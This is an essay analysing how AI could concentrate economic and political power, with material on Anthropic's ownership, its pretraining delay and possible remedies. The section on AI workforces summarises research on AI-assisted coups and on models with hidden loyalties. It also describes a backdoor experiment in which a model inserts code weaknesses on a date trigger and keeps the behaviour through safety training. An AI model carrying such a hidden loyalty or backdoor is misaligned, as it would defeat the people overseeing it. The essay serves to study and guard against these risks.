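Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without anyone seizing it. They say economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't run without people. People have influence openly through voting and consumer choice, and less visibly because companies need workers and governments need soldiers and taxpayers, all of whom can refuse. If AI does the work, refusing no longer gives people leverage. Losing influence in one area would then make losing it in another more likely. For example, companies that no longer need workers could pay for campaigns that weaken voters' influence.

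In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI's effect on governments' incentives with that of oil. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, while one that depends on oil revenue can neglect them. Drago and Laine fear that AI revenue would let governments that now depend on their people neglect them too.

Suppose a country has an income of $100 and taxes wages at 25 percent and capital income at 15 percent. With labor's share at 60 percent, the government collects $15 from workers and $6 from owners. If labor's share falls to 31 percent, it collects $7.75 from workers and $10.35 from owners. Total revenue falls from $21 to $18.10, and the part that workers pay falls from 71 to 43 percent. The same arithmetic applies to real budgets. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income and payroll taxes supplied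 about 84 percent of American federal revenue.

Whether governments would then neglect their citizens is less certain. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. The oil comparison suggests that a country's institutions before the windfall matter a great deal.

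This route doesn't require concentration among developers. Employers would still stop needing most workers even if competition drove every developer's profit to zero and millions of people owned the data centers. A falling labor share is more relevant here than a rising profit share, though it is an imperfect gauge of workers' leverage. Air traffic controllers, for example, earn a tiny part of national income but can stop every flight in the country. If a few tasks still need people, those who do them could have more bargaining power than ever, while everyone else has almost none.

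Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a sequence in which people hand consequential decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose any realistic way of getting it back. They warn that evidence for one step doesn't support the whole sequence. Companies are already delegating decisions to AI, which is evidence that the first step has begun. Customers and voters can still reverse those choices, and nobody has shown that they would lose that ability.

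### Control of an AI workforce

Taking over a country has always required many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or warn others. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, that chance would be about 90 percent.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help people seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leaders. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model that others, including the army, then adopt. Or a small group could have exclusive use of AI abilities such as designing weapons or planning cyberattacks. The plotters might be heads of state, executives of an AI company, or both working together.

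Evidence supports parts of this. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. So a developer can hide a behavior in a model, though responding to a simple trigger is far from having a loyalty that guides complicated plans in unfamiliar situations. Developers also have a mild form of exclusive use, since they use new models in their own research before customers get them. The claim that an AI workforce could carry out a coup remains conjecture.

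This route depends on who has the most capable systems, and profit matters only as a way to pay for them. Nvidia earns far more than any developer, but that income doesn't give it sole control of a large AI workforce. A developer with a long lead in capability would be more worrying, even if it were losing a lot of money.

### What experts judged

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over the following five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can change their answers in later rounds. Two of the risks bear directly on concentration. "Power centralization" covers AI-driven concentration of power and resources, and "competitive dynamics" covers companies or countries that release unsafe systems because they are racing.

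| | Power centralization | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, with no new measures | 18.0% | 16.6% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 12.1% to 24.8% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| The same chance, with practical and cost-effective measures | 11% | 7% |

The experts rated the two dangers about equally if no new measures are taken, so the study doesn't support treating either as the obvious priority. They did expect ordinary policy to do more about racing. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk can show a bigger improvement simply because its initial rating was higher, but racing started lower and still improved more. Asked to choose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent of the experts included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

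The 18 percent covers more than the risk of dictatorship. The study counts harm as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democratic norms. The financial threshold is about 0.3 percent of annual American output. The definition of power centralization also includes unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who expected great inequality but no loss of political freedom could have given it a high rating. The percentages are averages of personal beliefs, and nobody has checked them against events.

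### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's ownership shows how far economic rights can be separated from control within one company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of stock.

| Who holds the stock | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1 percent on almost everything, including the directors the trust doesn't choose |
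| The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| Public shareholders, and founders' ordinary shares | Yes | At most 49.9 percent, however many shares exist |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| The company's own Public Benefit Fund | Yes, about 5 percent of the company | None, unless the law requires them |

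Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, so there are roughly 17 billion shares in all, and the founders together own about a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent. Afterwards they would own about 2 percent of the company and still control 50.1 percent of the vote. Redistributing the founders' wealth, in other words, would not redistribute their control. Their voting share lapses only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days. (An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not part of it, as Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.)

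The trust is supposed to check the founders' power. Four of its five seats are filled, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Because the trust chooses most directors, it could in principle replace the management. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule it, and he thinks its members look better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety. Its power has never been publicly tested against the founders' wishes.

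Suppliers have a different kind of influence. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). If Anthropic ran short of money, its creditors and landlords might have more influence over it than anyone who could vote.

Founder control is common in technology. In 2025, 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public had more than one class of stock. Founder control matters more at an AI developer because the same people would direct the systems that could replace everyone else's work. It also has an advantage, since outside shareholders can't vote to remove managers who give up revenue for safety. Whether this protection benefits the public depends on the judgment of seven people and their successors.

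### The case for fewer developers

Having fewer, richer developers could also make AI safer. Suppose safety depends on every developer keeping an agreement, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping it. The chance that all of them comply is 66 percent with four developers and 35 percent with ten. A government with a limited number of qualified inspectors can also watch four companies more closely than ten.

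Olson's reasoning about lobbying applies to safety too. If an accident at one company would turn the public against all of them, research that prevents accidents benefits the whole industry, and a company with half the market has far more reason to pay for it than one with a hundredth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the opposite situation a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that commercial incentives can make the risks of AI more acute. Saeri and colleagues describe the same problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the whole burden while most of the benefit goes to others.

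Korinek and Vipra accept much of this, although they want a competitive market. They write that efforts to increase competition may conflict with efforts to regulate safety, and that governments may have to give up some of the benefits to consumers if AI becomes dangerous enough.

A small number of developers doesn't guarantee caution. If two companies are nearly level and the winner will keep its lead for good, each has a strong reason to hurry. Ten companies selling interchangeable models have less to gain from being first, since rivals will match them within weeks. How much the winner gains and how close the leaders are may therefore matter more than the number of competitors. A single dominant developer would not have to race, but it would not have to spend its profits on safety either. Nobody outside it could compare its models with others of similar ability, and a mistake in its model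 would affect every customer.

Merging American developers would also leave Chinese developers in the race. Amodei says American companies rarely lead them by more than six to twelve months.

### The delay and the accord

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement.

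Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For example, a developer that is three months ahead and earns an extra $1 billion a month until rivals match its model would lose half its lead, or $1.5 billion, by waiting six weeks. If every rival waited too, it would keep its lead.

The benefit looks much smaller when measured in time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median resulting delay in dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which its forecasters consider a slight underestimate. Other research at the company continues while pretraining is delayed. The estimate excludes whatever Anthropic gains from better security, which was the stated purpose of delaying pretraining.

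Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which the same forecasters expect would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model, so their similar results aren't independent confirmation. They explain that researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

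Critics consider this far too little. Häggström had compared developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

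The delay supports parts of both cases. Anthropic chose it while competing closely with OpenAI, so competition doesn't rule out caution. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that careful companies can start a "race to the top", because when job candidates choose Anthropic for a safety practice, other companies want to copy that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

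But the delay was small, and there is other evidence that competition limits what one company will do. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic, in its October prospectus, presents using AI to improve AI as its core plan and says it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. He also concluded that Anthropic would take most steps to slow down only if the whole industry did the same. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow down together.

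The industry's leaders are at least few enough to respond to one another quickly. Parekh reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed the idea two days earlier. Nvidia sells more chips when developers build faster, which suggests that concentrating profits among hardware companies would encourage caution less than concentrating them among developers.

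Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump also planned a ten-person oversight board (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Zachary Basu summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

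Getting six signatures at one meeting is easier than getting sixty, so the accord is some evidence that a concentrated industry can agree, but not yet evidence that the companies will accept real costs. An auditor's report that delayed a profitable release would be much better evidence of that.

### Matching the response to the problem

A remedy may do nothing if it addresses the wrong cause. In the economy where hardware owners gain, capital takes 69 percent of income and economic profit is zero. A 50 percent tax on economic profit would raise nothing there, and breaking up the developers would not help workers because the developers already compete. Where a few developers gain, capital takes 47 percent and profit 22, so the same tax would raise 11 percent of national income. A 20 percent tax on capital income and profit together would raise about 14 percent of national income in either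 economy, though it would also discourage people from building the machines.

| Problem | Response | Risk to safety |
|---|---|---|
| A few developers charge far above cost | Competition policy | High for open release and forced sharing of research, low for easier switching |
| Owners of capital receive most income, with or without unusual profits | Capital taxes that pay for a basic income, or ownership stakes for everyone | Low, unless data centers move to countries with weaker rules or the government wants its shares to rise |
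| One company earns an enormous windfall | Profit-sharing pledges | Low, but companies can revise them |
| A few people control the most capable systems | Audits, inspectors inside companies, limits on exclusive use | Low, unless the supervisors gain control themselves |

*Competition policy.* Korinek and Vipra list many possible measures. Common technical standards would let businesses switch models easily, and merger reviews could stop developers from buying potential rivals. Rules like those for electric utilities could require similar terms for similar customers. None of these measures would spread dangerous abilities, as long as developers may still refuse dangerous customers.

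Mandatory sharing of research results is riskier. If it cut the leader's advantage from three months to one, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would put the leader behind its rival. Encouraging open-weight models lowers prices the most, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Antitrust law can also hinder caution, because rivals who agree to delay products may be breaking it. A legal requirement to wait would avoid that problem.

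*Capital taxes and ownership stakes.* *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* favors universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of productive assets, or a universal basic income that is paid from capital taxes and rises with capital income. It concludes that these policies are the most likely to reduce inequality for the long term if machines can do all essential work. They would also help with the problem Drago and Laine describe, since people who own the machines have a claim to income even if nobody needs their labor. They would still rely on the government to enforce that claim.

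A government that owns shares in a company it regulates has a conflict of interest. If it owned 10 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion, a safety order that cut the company's value by a fifth would reduce the value of the government's stake by $30 billion. Giving the shares directly to citizens, or to a fund that regulators don't control, would reduce the conflict, though voters might still dislike safety orders that cost them money.

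*Profit-sharing pledges.* *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes the best-known pledge of this kind. A company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever reach a noticeable share of world output. Under one of the paper's illustrative schedules, the company owes nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and a much larger share of profits above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the first threshold is about $120 billion. Nvidia's annualized profit of $261 billion exceeds it by $141 billion, so Nvidia would owe about $1.4 billion. The clause is meant for much larger profits than any company earns now.

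A pledge to share a windfall is easiest to sign when the windfall seems remote, and OpenAI's history shows the weakness of such pledges. Its early investors accepted a limit on their returns, reportedly 100 times the investment in Microsoft's case, with any profits beyond the limit going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2024, after raising $6.6 billion, OpenAI committed to a restructuring that would leave the nonprofit with a minority stake. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund already holds its shares, worth about $75 billion at the closing price on November 20, so it doesn't depend on a future promise in the same way.

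None of the economic remedies would stop a small group from misusing AI systems that only it can use. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to powerful capabilities so that no group has them alone. Sharing access conflicts with the usual advice on misuse, which is to let as few people as possible use a dangerous model. One compromise would be to give access to courts, legislatures and independent auditors without publishing the model.

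Amodei proposes independent evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. He also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports both ideas. He expects disputes over the decisions but prefers them to trusting companies to judge their own risks. A government with this authority could use it to favor a friendly developer or reserve the best systems for itself. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to limit this, and courts and legislators would need access to the evidence behind each order.
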